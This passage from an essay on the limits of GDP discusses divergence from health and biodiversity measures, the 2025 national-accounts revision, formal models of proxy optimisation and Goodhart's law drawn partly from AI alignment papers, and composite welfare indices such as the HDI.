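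According to the caption, the chart covers 2000 to 2020, and healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s and began to decline before COVID-19. But the axis runs to 2021, so the last point is from the pandemic. The chart is therefore better evidence of the stall than of how far healthy life expectancy would have fallen without the virus.

Between 2003 and 2014, median GDP per head in Eastern Africa rose from $509 to $846, or by 66 per cent, while the Biodiversity Intactness Index fell from 73 to 68 per cent. This index, from the Natural History Museum in London, estimates how much of an area's original wildlife remains, with 100 per cent for an undisturbed place. The report that uses these biodiversity figures dates from 2026, twelve years after they stop, and gaps like this help explain why ministers turn to GDP.

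The charts don't show that growth damaged health or wildlife, because other causes could explain the changes. American health could have worsened for reasons that have little to do with output, and might have worsened more had the country been poorer. In Eastern Africa, a growing population could have cleared land for farms whether or not income per head rose. Growth may also have done some of the damage, for example if farmers cleared forest to grow crops for sale. To work out how much growth contributed, a researcher would need to know what would have happened in the same places with less growth. The group also chose two cases that illustrate its argument, so the cases don't show how often GDP and the other measures diverge.

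*Counting what counts*, a page on the report from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, says that Eastern Africa's economies "have flourished" as their ecosystems weakened. "Flourished" is too strong a word for $846 per person a year. Many people there still lack things that growth could buy, and a defender of GDP could use the same chart to argue for more growth.

The charts establish only that GDP failed as a description in these two cases. Someone who knew only that income per head had risen, and concluded that healthy lives were getting longer or that nature was holding up, would have been wrong. The charts can't settle whether governments made things worse by pursuing GDP.

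### The 2025 revision of the accounts

Statisticians have dealt with part of the problem inside the accounts. On 10 June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recommended that member states consider the new edition of the SNA as the international standard. The edition gives more prominence to *net domestic product* (NDP), which statisticians calculate by subtracting the wear on fixed capital and the depletion of natural resources from GDP. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024) called growth in NDP the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", to be used alongside growth in GDP. In this respect statisticians have moved back towards Kuznets, whose national income already subtracted worn-out equipment.

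NDP is typically 10 to 25 per cent lower than GDP, according to International Monetary Fund estimates republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Subtracting the depletion of non-renewable resources makes little difference in most countries but a substantial one where extractive industries such as mining are important.

The new standard won't change published figures immediately. Harper and Bese Goksu (2025), in *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, set a target window of 2029 to 2030 and expect EU countries to start in 2029. Timing will depend on countries' funding and skills, and some still haven't adopted the previous edition, from 2008.

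In the valley, NDP would rise by 21 per cent, from 940 to 1,140, compared with 35 per cent for GDP. The felled trees would count as a loss, but only at their timber value. Wages for care would still count as new production, because the revision leaves unpaid care outside the main accounts, and the landowner's gain would still be averaged across everyone.

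## When pursuing a partial measure harms what it omits

The charts of income, health and biodiversity don't show whether governments did harm by pursuing GDP. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked what would have to be true for pursuing a partial measure to cause harm. Some of their arguments concern scarce resources, which people take from everything else when they push a partial measure as far as it will go. Others concern measurement error, since people who pick the highest scores also tend to pick those with the largest errors.

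### A model of scarce resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who gives a machine an incomplete statement of what she wants. Neth points out that the same model fits an education office that cares about schooling but measures test scores.

The model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. For a school, these might be reading, mathematics, history and the liking for learning. It has four other parts:

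- *True utility* (u) is a number for how good the whole state is, so it represents the target. It goes up whenever one feature goes up and the others stay the same.
- The *proxy* (û) depends on only some of the features and goes up with each of those.
- The *resource limit* restricts the total cost, which goes up with every feature. A state is *feasible* if its cost is within the limit.
- Each feature has a *lower bound*, the least it can be. A school can't teach fewer than zero hours of history.

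An optimiser then moves from one feasible state to another, by almost any route, and eventually reaches the highest proxy value that the resources allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if this process settles on a state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there.

Suppose the process has settled on a state where the school still teaches some history, which the proxy omits. If the school teaches slightly less history, the proxy stays the same, but this frees some resources, because every feature uses resources. Resource use changes continuously, so the freed resources are enough for some increase in mathematics, and any such increase raises the proxy. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, so the process hadn't reached the maximum. The same argument works for any omitted feature above its lower bound.

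If a proxy counts mathematics but not history, an optimiser that follows it will give up an hour of history for even one more minute of mathematics, however much history matters.

The theorem assumes that every feature competes for resources. If children who like learning also score better in mathematics, a head teacher who neglects their liking for learning also lowers their scores, and may save no resources. The model has no such links, because it lets an optimiser lower one feature without changing the others. The theorem therefore applies best to omitted features that contribute little to the proxy.

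The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the target increases with the features in the proxy, so Neth can extend the theorem to correlated proxies. In that case, the target might be x alone and the proxy y alone. For example, schools pay for advertising and teaching from the same budget. If an office judges schools by applications, an optimiser that could get all its applications from advertising would stop paying for teaching.

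### Two features worked through

In Neth's example there are only two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is their sum, u = x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each additional unit of a feature doubles its cost, so a moderate amount of both features costs less than a lot of one. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

The example starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where the cost is 8 + 8 = 16, which leaves 4 to spare. The table shows an optimiser using up the spare resources before it starts to cut beauty. The last column gives how much x it gains, at that point, for each small unit of y it gives up.

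| x (the proxy) | y (omitted) | Cost | True utility | Gain in x per unit of y |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 16 | 6.00 | nothing given up yet |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 20 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 20 | 6.00 | 0.25 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 20 | 5.17 | 0.11 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 20 | 4.25 | no y left |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, because happiness can increase without reducing beauty. After that, each unit of beauty given up adds less than one unit of happiness, so every exchange lowers true utility, and the losses grow as the exchanges continue. The proxy rises at every step, while true utility ends 1.75 below where it started. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each feature and a true utility of 6.64.

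From a poorer start, however, true utility ends higher than it began. At x = 2 and y = 2, true utility is 4.00 and most of the resources are unused. The optimiser can raise x to 4 without changing y, which brings true utility to 6.00. It then follows the last three rows of the table to the same end point. True utility there is 4.25, well below the 6.00 reached on the way.

An optimiser at (3, 3) could also go straight to x = 3.2 and y = 0, which would raise the proxy slightly but reduce true utility from 6.00 to 3.20.

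Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a larger case, a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, it is highest when each is about 7.07. That leaves nothing for diversity or well-being, so total utility is about 14.14 if neither can fall below zero. In the simulation, true utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two quantities the proxy contained.

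### Why the theorem alone does not prove harm

Driving every omitted feature to its lower bound isn't always a mistake, though it sounds bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal".

In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of either feature uses the same amount of the resource, but a unit of y adds twice as much true utility. If neither feature can fall below zero, the best feasible state is x = 0 and y = 5, with a true utility of 10. The proxy is also highest in that state. A school that drops handwriting drills to make time for reading may be in this position, since handwriting is worth something, but perhaps never as much as what the school could do with the time.

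So the argument against the proxy also requires the premise that it is bad for all the omitted features to be at their lower bounds. The disagreement is about which condition justifies this premise.

### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, concerns the states that are within the resource limit and have at least a given level of true utility, whether or not they meet the lower bounds. For every level, the set of these states must be *compact*, which means that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world too much in one direction leads to a state that is either over the resource limit or undesirable.

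The happiness-and-beauty example meets the condition. Neither feature can exceed 4.32, because 2^4.32 is already about 20, so a state with a true utility of at least 4 needs at least −0.32 of each feature. The example with x + 2y doesn't meet the condition, because an optimiser could lower x to −100 and raise y to 105, giving a true utility of 110, and continue in that direction forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the gain in true utility from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. They show that, given some technical assumptions, Compactness holds if returns diminish so that every feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows.

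Their main theorem is that Compactness is equivalent to a guarantee of harm. Under this guarantee, if some feature that a proxy omits can fall far enough, maximising the proxy will eventually push true utility down to any given level, however terrible, or below it. If beauty could fall to −10, for instance, the optimiser would end with 4.32 of happiness and a true utility of −5.68.

One of Neth's two objections is that the lower bounds may not be low enough. From (2, 2), maximising the proxy does no harm overall, because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −1, true utility would end at 3.29, and there would be harm overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that their theorem requires low enough bounds, so it isn't wrong. But it doesn't explain the harm in ordinary cases, where the lower bounds are fixed. The amount of history a school teaches and the number of trees in a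 forest, for example, can't fall below zero.

Neth also objects that Compactness rules out any target with a worst possible value. If true utility can never fall below some level, the set of states with at least that level includes everything within the resource limit, which stretches downwards without end. For example, an S-shaped curve could convert the totals in the table into grades between 0 and 1, with 0.998 for the start and 0.986 for the end. The ranking stays the same and the proxy does the same kind of damage, yet Compactness now fails. A condition that depends on the choice of scale in this way can't be the real explanation of the harm.

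### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires at least one omitted feature to be above its lower bound in every feasible state that maximizes true utility. The proxy's maximum has every omitted feature at its lower bound, so under this condition it can't maximize true utility.

*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would.

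Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility at the start minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. The table gives both for the two starting points.

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| True utility at the start | 6.00 | 4.00 |
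| True utility at the proxy's maximum | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Highest feasible true utility | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Ideal proxy loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Minimal Balance | holds | holds |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails |

Minimal Balance is easy to accept. Applied to schools, it requires only that the best school the town could afford would do something that the average mark doesn't count. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a fair settlement would give something to at least one unrepresented party. The condition fails only if everything the proxy omits is like the handwriting drills. But such a weak condition supports only a weak conclusion, that pursuing a proxy won't lead to the best feasible state. Education offices don't expect to reach that state anyway, so the result matters little to them.

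The conclusion from Actual Balance would worry an education office, but the condition is much more demanding. It requires that something outside the average mark be so important that losing it completely would outweigh any feasible improvement in everything else. Whether that is plausible depends on how good things already are. In the example, a starting point with equal amounts of both features meets the condition only if there is more than about 2.12 of each. A school whose pupils already read well would probably be worse off if it gave up history, science and music for slightly higher marks, but one whose pupils can't read might be right to give up all three for a few years.

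By the same reasoning, the argument from Actual Balance is weaker for GDP in poor countries, which have more to gain from growth, than in rich ones, which have more to lose. Neth supports Actual Balance by suggesting that there is usually some reason for the way things are. This is more convincing when things are tolerable than when they are miserable.

People can accept these conditions without believing that an exact score for schooling or welfare exists. Minimal Balance only requires them to know which states are best, while Actual Balance requires them to know which states are better than others. Compactness requires a numerical scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful.

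All these results concern the long run. The omitted features reach their lower bounds only when the proxy reaches its maximum, and the model doesn't determine how long that takes. Most schools never reach that point, because laws, habits and parents keep some history on the timetable. Proxy failure can still begin much earlier, as it did after the second row of the worked example, but Neth's conditions don't predict when. In a related model, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable optimiser of a flawed proxy brings about disaster, and that one with limited capabilities can improve on the starting level.

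### People who care about the target

Teachers and doctors usually care about the target as well as the proxy, unlike the optimiser in these models, which maximises only the proxy. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated people who compete on a proxy but also want to do their job well. Those with low proxy scores risk being replaced by others who copy the winners' practices.

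Braganza represents the quality of a proxy as the angle between the proxy and the goal. The cosine of the angle gives the effect on the goal of work aimed entirely at the proxy, relative to work aimed directly at the goal. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so work aimed at the proxy does half as much good. At 90 degrees it does no good, and at 120 degrees it does harm. In the simulations, practices drifted towards the proxy but settled at a fairly stable level of corruption before they were aimed entirely at it. That level depended on the angle and on how strongly people cared about the goal.

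These results are about simulated people, but they help explain why a flawed measure may stay in use for decades without ruining a profession. They also depend on the assumption, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't make, that a good enough proxy continues to serve the goal however hard people pursue it.

### Harm from a proxy that omits nothing

A proxy can be dangerous even when it takes everything into account. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) use a scale from 0 to 1, which limits how bad the worst outcome can be, so Neth's objection about unbounded harm doesn't apply. They suppose that researchers can check that a proxy gives the correct value for nearly every state of the world, and ask how many errors are enough for disaster.

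Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. If both trains go straight on, the value is 0.9. If only one turns, the value is 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. A proxy could be right about the first three states but give the crash a value of 1. Anyone who maximised that proxy would crash the trains.

Cross and colleagues prove that if no state is perfect and some are better than others, a single wrong value can always produce such a proxy. The proof doesn't show that most proxies with one error are like this. If the error had been to rate the crash at 0.3, for example, it would have done no harm.

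### Selecting on a noisy measure

The statistical arguments need no resource limit and no omitted feature. Suppose that an office measures exactly what it wants to measure, but with random error:

M = G + noise

Here G is the true value and M is the measured one. Assume that both G and the noise follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, that the noise averages zero, and that it is independent of G. The expected true value of something with a given measurement is then

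expected G = average + (M − average) × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

where var is the *variance*, the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose the true quality of schools averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 8, and the yearly test adds an error with a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 64 and 36, so true quality accounts for 0.64 of the variance in scores. A school that scores 85 is 25 points above average, and its expected true quality is 60 + 0.64 × 25 = 76. The other 9 points are luck, on average. An office that rewards the top school should expect it to score lower on the next test.

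The office was still right to prefer the higher score. A school that scores 75 has an expected quality of 69.6, and schools with lower scores have lower expected quality. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), this kind of error looks like the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because anyone who knows the variances can correct for it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign". As the office raises its cut-off, the expected quality of the remaining schools continues to rise, even though the correlation between their scores and their quality falls towards zero. The correlation falls because the remaining scores are close together, so the differences between them indicate little about quality.

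Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption of independence. If the noise has a covariance c with G, the fraction becomes

(var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(noise) + 2c)

They assume that G varies more than the noise, which keeps the fraction positive, but without that assumption it can be negative. For example, if quality has a variance of 36, the noise has a variance of 100 and their covariance is −50, the fraction is −14/36, or about −0.39. The negative covariance means that worse schools tend to have more flattering errors. A school that scores ten points above average is then expected to be about four points below average in quality. Something like this could happen if the schools with the most to fear from the test also did the most to inflate their results.

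### When large errors are common

Normal distributions produce few extreme values. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, but some people are thousands of times as rich as the average. Wealth has a *heavy tail*, which means that the probability of very large values falls off more slowly than in any exponential distribution.

Errors can have heavy tails too. Suppose a clerk occasionally types an extra digit, so that a school with a mark of 62 appears in the table with 620. If an office selects schools with recorded marks above 65, most of them will be good. If it raises the threshold to 200, it will find only typing errors, and the selected schools will be no better on average than schools chosen at random.

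*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works this out for several distributions. It writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the target and ξ is the error, which is independent of the target in most of its cases. The table shows how stricter selection affects the expected target.

| Target | Error | Effect on the expected target |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | continues to rise |
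| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | rises, then levels off |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | rises, then falls back towards its level without selection |

The fall in the last row comes from a property of power laws. Errors that pass a higher threshold tend to pass it by more. In one of the cases, they pass it by two-thirds of the threshold on average. Suppose the cut-off is a score of 3. Candidates with a true value of 0.8 need an error of at least 2.2 to pass, and those who pass score 4.47 on average. Candidates with a true value of 0.2 need an error of at least 2.8, and those who pass score 4.87 on average. So among the candidates who pass, the worse ones tend to have higher scores.

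El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this. When errors are heavy-tailed and the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the target, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures are for an unfavourable case. If the target has a much heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes more reliable at the top. This may be true for an investor looking for the rare company that will grow a thousandfold.

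Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reached a similar result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, using different notation: U = X + V, where U is the proxy, X the error and V the true value. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V returns to its original level as selection becomes extreme. If the error has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit.

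With independent errors, selection that is too strict can undo everything milder selection gained, but it doesn't leave the target below its original average. The target can fall below that average only if the error depends on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors. Although the errors average zero for every candidate, the expected target falls without limit as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example, where the target can't fall below zero and the candidates closest to zero tend to have the largest errors. Strict selection then drives the expected target towards zero, and the fall is faster when the tail of the errors is lighter. To predict the harm, an evaluator therefore needs to know which candidates have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

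These papers use some of the same words for different things.

| | Equation | "Weak" | "Strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | M = G + ξ | among the top scores, the correlation is close to zero | among the top scores, the correlation is negative |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | M = G + ξ in the results, but G = M + ξ in the description of the model | the expected target stays below its maximum | the expected target falls to its minimum |
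| Kwa and colleagues | U = X + V | not used | not used; "catastrophic" means that V is no better than without selection |

A power-law error that is independent of the target is therefore "strong" in the 2024 sense but only "weak" in the 2025 sense.

Direct evidence on how heavy the tails are in practice is scarce. Kwa and colleagues examined programs that score chatbot answers and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails, although they think the errors are probably not independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails arise when a measured system changes its own surroundings. They simulated a program that recommends content to a user, and chose its settings with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 random settings, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal, but the setting that scored best on the measure achieved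 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting. They describe the example as suggestive, not as compelling evidence.

### The four types

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the ways a proxy can diverge from its target into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types, and note that these often occur together.

In the *regressional* type, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. The school with a score of 85 is an example, as are the heavy-tailed cases with independent errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this type unavoidable for any inexact measure. The equation relating measure to target is the same at every score, and only the error's share grows.

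The *extremal* type occurs when a relationship that held in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. This may happen because people used too simple a formula, or because conditions are different at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. The happiness-and-beauty example is also extremal. Someone who saw only the first step, from 6.00 to 6.58, would conclude that more happiness always means a better state.

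*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a smaller example, in which a program can give three answers. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy ratings are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The program normally gives the worst answer only 2 per cent of the time, so quality and rating have a correlation of about 0.88 over its usual output. But a program that maximises the rating will always give the worst answer.

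In the *causal* type, someone acts to change the measure, and this changes its relationship with the target. Well-funded schools may teach both mathematics and history well, so that high mathematics marks go with good history teaching. If a head teacher then moves hours from history to mathematics, the mathematics marks go up and the history teaching gets worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem belongs here as well as under the extremal type, because their optimiser changes the world instead of choosing among existing cases. A family that picks a school by its average mark faces only the regressional and extremal types, as long as nobody responds to the choice, but an office that uses the mark to steer schools also faces the causal type.

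The *adversarial* type involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, along with the supposed case of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras for the reward. Neth acknowledges that the models of scarce resources contain no such people. The statistical models can represent them indirectly, as errors that are largest for the worst candidates, and these are the errors that can leave the target worse than it would be without selection.

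*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the adversarial type is too broad and that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters because counting every top scorer that disappoints as a case of Goodhart's law makes harmful proxies look more common than they are. With ordinary, independent noise, the top score may be an overestimate, but a higher score is still a better bet, so the overestimate is not in itself proxy failure.

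## The case for one better number

In the models of scarce resources, a measure does harm because of what it omits, so one remedy is a number that omits less. Supporters want statisticians to combine income, health, schooling and other features into a *composite index*, one number computed from several indicators by a fixed rule. Governments would publish it beside GDP or in its place as a *headline number*, a single figure that sums up how a country is doing.

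### Why one number

Anyone who acts on several indicators has to weigh them against each other. Fleurbaey (2026) points out in *On dashboards and indicators* that if a government's decisions are consistent, they follow some ranking of the possible outcomes, which a numerical score can represent. A minister who has only a *dashboard*, a set of indicators reported side by side, must therefore make the overall judgement alone.

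Inconsistent decisions are wasteful. Suppose an education office can pay for one of two programmes in spring and one of two in autumn. In spring it turns down a programme that would raise history marks by three points and chooses one that raises mathematics marks by one. In autumn it turns down three points in mathematics for one in history. It gains one point in each subject, when the opposite choices would have gained three. An index with any fixed positive weights would have ruled out at least one of these decisions. But this doesn't mean every office should use the same index, or that anyone can write down the right one in advance.

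Even the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, whose main proposal is a dashboard, accepts that a dashboard can't clearly show whether a country is better off overall, or by how much, when one indicator improves and another gets worse, or when they improve at different rates.

Another reason to prefer a single number is that it attracts public attention. The 2009 Stiglitz commission, which Fleurbaey quotes, reported a common criticism of dashboards, that they lack "the powerful attraction of a single headline figure". People the UN group consulted warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default. *'Beyond GDP' Requires Replacement Not Just Additional Metrics* (2026) argues that governments should replace GDP with a better aggregate, and compares the candidates by how similar to GDP people would think they are. Being a single figure is not enough, though. The Human Development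 Index has existed since 1990, but Felice (2016), in *The Misty Grail*, found that no new indicator had succeeded in replacing GDP.

Supporters also argue that an index makes the weighting of indicators easier to check. A reader who looks through 31 indicators and concludes that the country is doing badly has weighted them somehow, but nobody can check how. The designers of an index have to choose the weights and can publish them, so others can object. Eurofound's *Multidimensional Progress Index (MPI)* (2026) lets users change the weights on its six dimensions and see how each country's results change.

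### Building an index

The designer of a composite index has to put the indicators on a common scale, give each a weight, and choose a rule for combining them. For example, the UN Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) scores health, education and income each from 0 to 1.

For health, the programme uses life expectancy at birth, with 20 years as the bottom of the scale and 85 as the top:

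health score = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

A country with a life expectancy of 72 therefore scores 52/65, or 0.8. The education score combines the years of schooling adults have had with the years children can expect. For income, the programme takes the logarithm of national income per head, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Doubling income adds the same amount to the score whether a country starts at $2,000 a head or $20,000. According to *Reconstructing the Human Development Index at the Individual Level from Survey Microdata* (2026), the logarithm reflects the assumption that each further increase in income does less to expand what people can do.

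Until 2009 the HDI was the *arithmetic mean* of the three scores, their sum divided by three. The programme then changed to the *geometric mean*, the cube root of their product, so that a country could no longer fully make up for a very low score with high scores on the other two.

Suppose one country scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three measures, and another scores 0.7 on all three. The arithmetic mean is 2.1/3 = 0.70 for both. The geometric mean is ∛(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3) = ∛0.243, or about 0.62, for the first country and 0.70 for the second.

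Both means belong to one family, which da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, describe with a single formula. With equal weights, it is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the x's are the scores, n is how many there are, and the designer chooses p. The lower p is, the more the lowest score counts.

| Rule | p | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
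|---|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | approaching 0 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Lowest score only | approaching −∞ | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The choice of rule also affects how much a government gains from improving each area. If the uneven country raises its 0.3 to 0.4, its arithmetic mean rises by 0.03, the same as raising a 0.9 to 1.0. Its geometric mean rises by 0.06 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so a government that wants a better HDI has reason to work on its weakest area.

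The geometric mean still doesn't set a minimum for each score. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 ranks above one with 0.6 in all three, however bad a health score of 0.3 is. If any score is zero, the mean is also zero.

To test how much the rule for combining scores affects a ranking, da Silva Vieira and colleagues invented ten countries with scores for carbon emissions, use of materials, life expectancy, education and income. Country E does very well on everything except income, where it scores 0.43, and it ranks second by the arithmetic mean, third by the geometric mean and fourth by the lowest score. Country D, which is mediocre on everything, rises from fifth by the arithmetic mean to third by the lowest score. The averaging methods produced similar rankings, with rank correlations of up to 0.98. Methods that compare countries in pairs, some of which can veto a country for one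 very bad score, produced rankings that had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.60 with those from the averages. The researchers included two extreme countries on purpose, so the results show that the rule can change a ranking but not how often it would with real data.

They also listed nine conditions for a good index of well-being, such as limiting how far one feature can make up for another and penalizing inequality. None of the methods they reviewed meets all nine.

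### Choosing the weights

The UN expert group separates weights that come from patterns in the data from weights that someone chooses on ethical or conceptual grounds.

Principal component analysis, a common data-driven method, finds the weighted combination of indicators that captures the most variation between countries. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues write that it identifies "what varies most, not what matters most". It can give clean air a negative weight if richer countries pollute more. The weights still express a value judgement, though nobody has made it deliberately.

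The HDI gives equal weights to its three dimensions. Fleurbaey traces this to a principle associated with the mathematician Laplace, that one should treat things equally unless there is a reason to treat them differently. Equal weights are easy to explain, but the UN expert group calls them "essentially arbitrary". Their effect also depends on the scale used for each dimension. Under the arithmetic mean, raising the top of the life-expectancy scale from 85 to 98 years would reduce what each extra year adds, before averaging, from 1/65 to 1/78 of a point. Health would count for one-sixth less, although its official weight would still be a third.

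Experts or the public can set the weights by discussion instead. This makes the judgements explicit, but the result depends on how the organisers frame the questions and on whom they invite.

Preference-based weights come from what people want for their own lives. Researchers can ask people to choose between combinations of income and health, look at the choices they already make, or estimate how strongly each feature predicts satisfaction with life. One way to use the results is to calculate *equivalent income*. Suppose a woman earns 30,000 crowns a year and has chronic back pain, and would be just as satisfied with 24,000 crowns and good health. Her equivalent income is 24,000 crowns. The method allows for differences between people, since someone else with the same pain might give up only 1,000 crowns to be rid of it. But such preferences are hard to find out, and a feature that predicts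 satisfaction may not be what people think most important.

Another option is to let every country use the weights that favour it most. da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that a rich country with a ruined environment could then give the environment a weight of zero and rank first. The designer has to set minimum weights to prevent this, and so make the judgement the method was supposed to avoid.

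### Measuring welfare in consumption

In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) built an index whose weights come from a model of what people value. They imagine a person who will spend her life in some country without knowing whether she will be rich or poor, have much leisure or little, or die young. They then calculate the factor, λ, by which they would have to multiply her annual consumption in the United States to make her indifferent between living there and living in, say, France. If λ is 0.9, welfare in France is 90 per cent of the American level.

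In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of λ is the sum of four terms:

- the difference in life expectancy, as a fraction of American life expectancy, multiplied by the value of a year of life in the other country
- the difference in the logarithm of average consumption
- the difference in the value of leisure
- minus half the difference in the variance of the logarithm of consumption, which measures inequality

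Inequality matters because the model assumes that an extra crown is worth less to a person who already has many. Suppose half the people in a country consume 50 crowns each and the other half 150. The average is 100, but a person who didn't know which half she would be in would be equally happy with a guaranteed 86.6 (the geometric mean of 50 and 150). In this model, that much inequality is as bad as losing 13 per cent of average consumption.

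France's GDP per head in 2005 was 67 per cent of America's, and its consumption per head was 60 per cent. But French life expectancy was about 80 years, against 77 in America, people worked 535 hours a year per head of population, against 877, and consumption was more equal. Each of these three differences added roughly ten percentage points, which brought French welfare to 92 per cent of the American level.

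Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between their welfare measure and GDP per head, which is a good reason to keep using GDP for some purposes. If one country is fifty times as rich as another, there is little doubt about which is better off, even if GDP is a poor measure of welfare. But across the 13 countries for which they had detailed household surveys, the median gap between welfare and income was about 35 per cent. When countries' incomes differ greatly, the correlation can be almost perfect even if GDP is badly wrong about particular countries. Some of the agreement is also built in, since both measures include consumption.

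Anyone who thinks GDP is good enough has to say for what purpose. It is a poor guide, for example, to whether the French would be better off working American hours, because it includes what they would produce in the extra time but not the leisure they would lose.

On this measure, GDP overstated welfare in most developing countries, partly because shorter lives reduced welfare there by 15 to 50 per cent. But GDP also understated progress between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, when welfare grew by an average of 3.1 per cent a year and income by only 2.1 per cent. The difference came mostly from people living longer.

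Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* notes that all these figures depend on the model, but that the results held up when Jones and Klenow tried other assumptions. The model uses one set of preferences for everyone, so it doesn't capture the possibility that French people value leisure more than Americans do.

### The indicators that the UN group could not agree on

The UN expert group recommended developing a small number of headline indicators and reporting them regularly alongside GDP. It listed designing and testing them among the tasks for the UN system and international organisations. Its members deliberated extensively but could not agree on any particular indicator, so their report presents two as illustrations.

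One such number is household disposable income per head, adjusted for inequality. The adjustment would raise the figure for countries with less inequality than the global median in a base year, and lower it for countries with more.

The report doesn't specify the formula, but one could use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all the income. Suppose the adjustment multiplies average income by (1 − Gini)/(1 − reference Gini), and the reference is 0.36. If two countries both have an average income of $20,000, the one with a Gini of 0.28 would have an adjusted income of $22,500, and the one with a Gini of 0.46 would have $16,875. Most countries already have the data for this calculation, but the adjusted figure omits health, schooling and the environment.

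The other illustration comes from a 2026 paper by Benoît Decerf, Marc Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Nora Lustig. Their measure starts with income adjusted for inequality, then reduces it wherever a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median, in health, environmental quality or another non-monetary dimension. The size of each reduction would depend on people's preferences. Researchers have estimated how people value life expectancy but have yet to derive the weights for some other dimensions.

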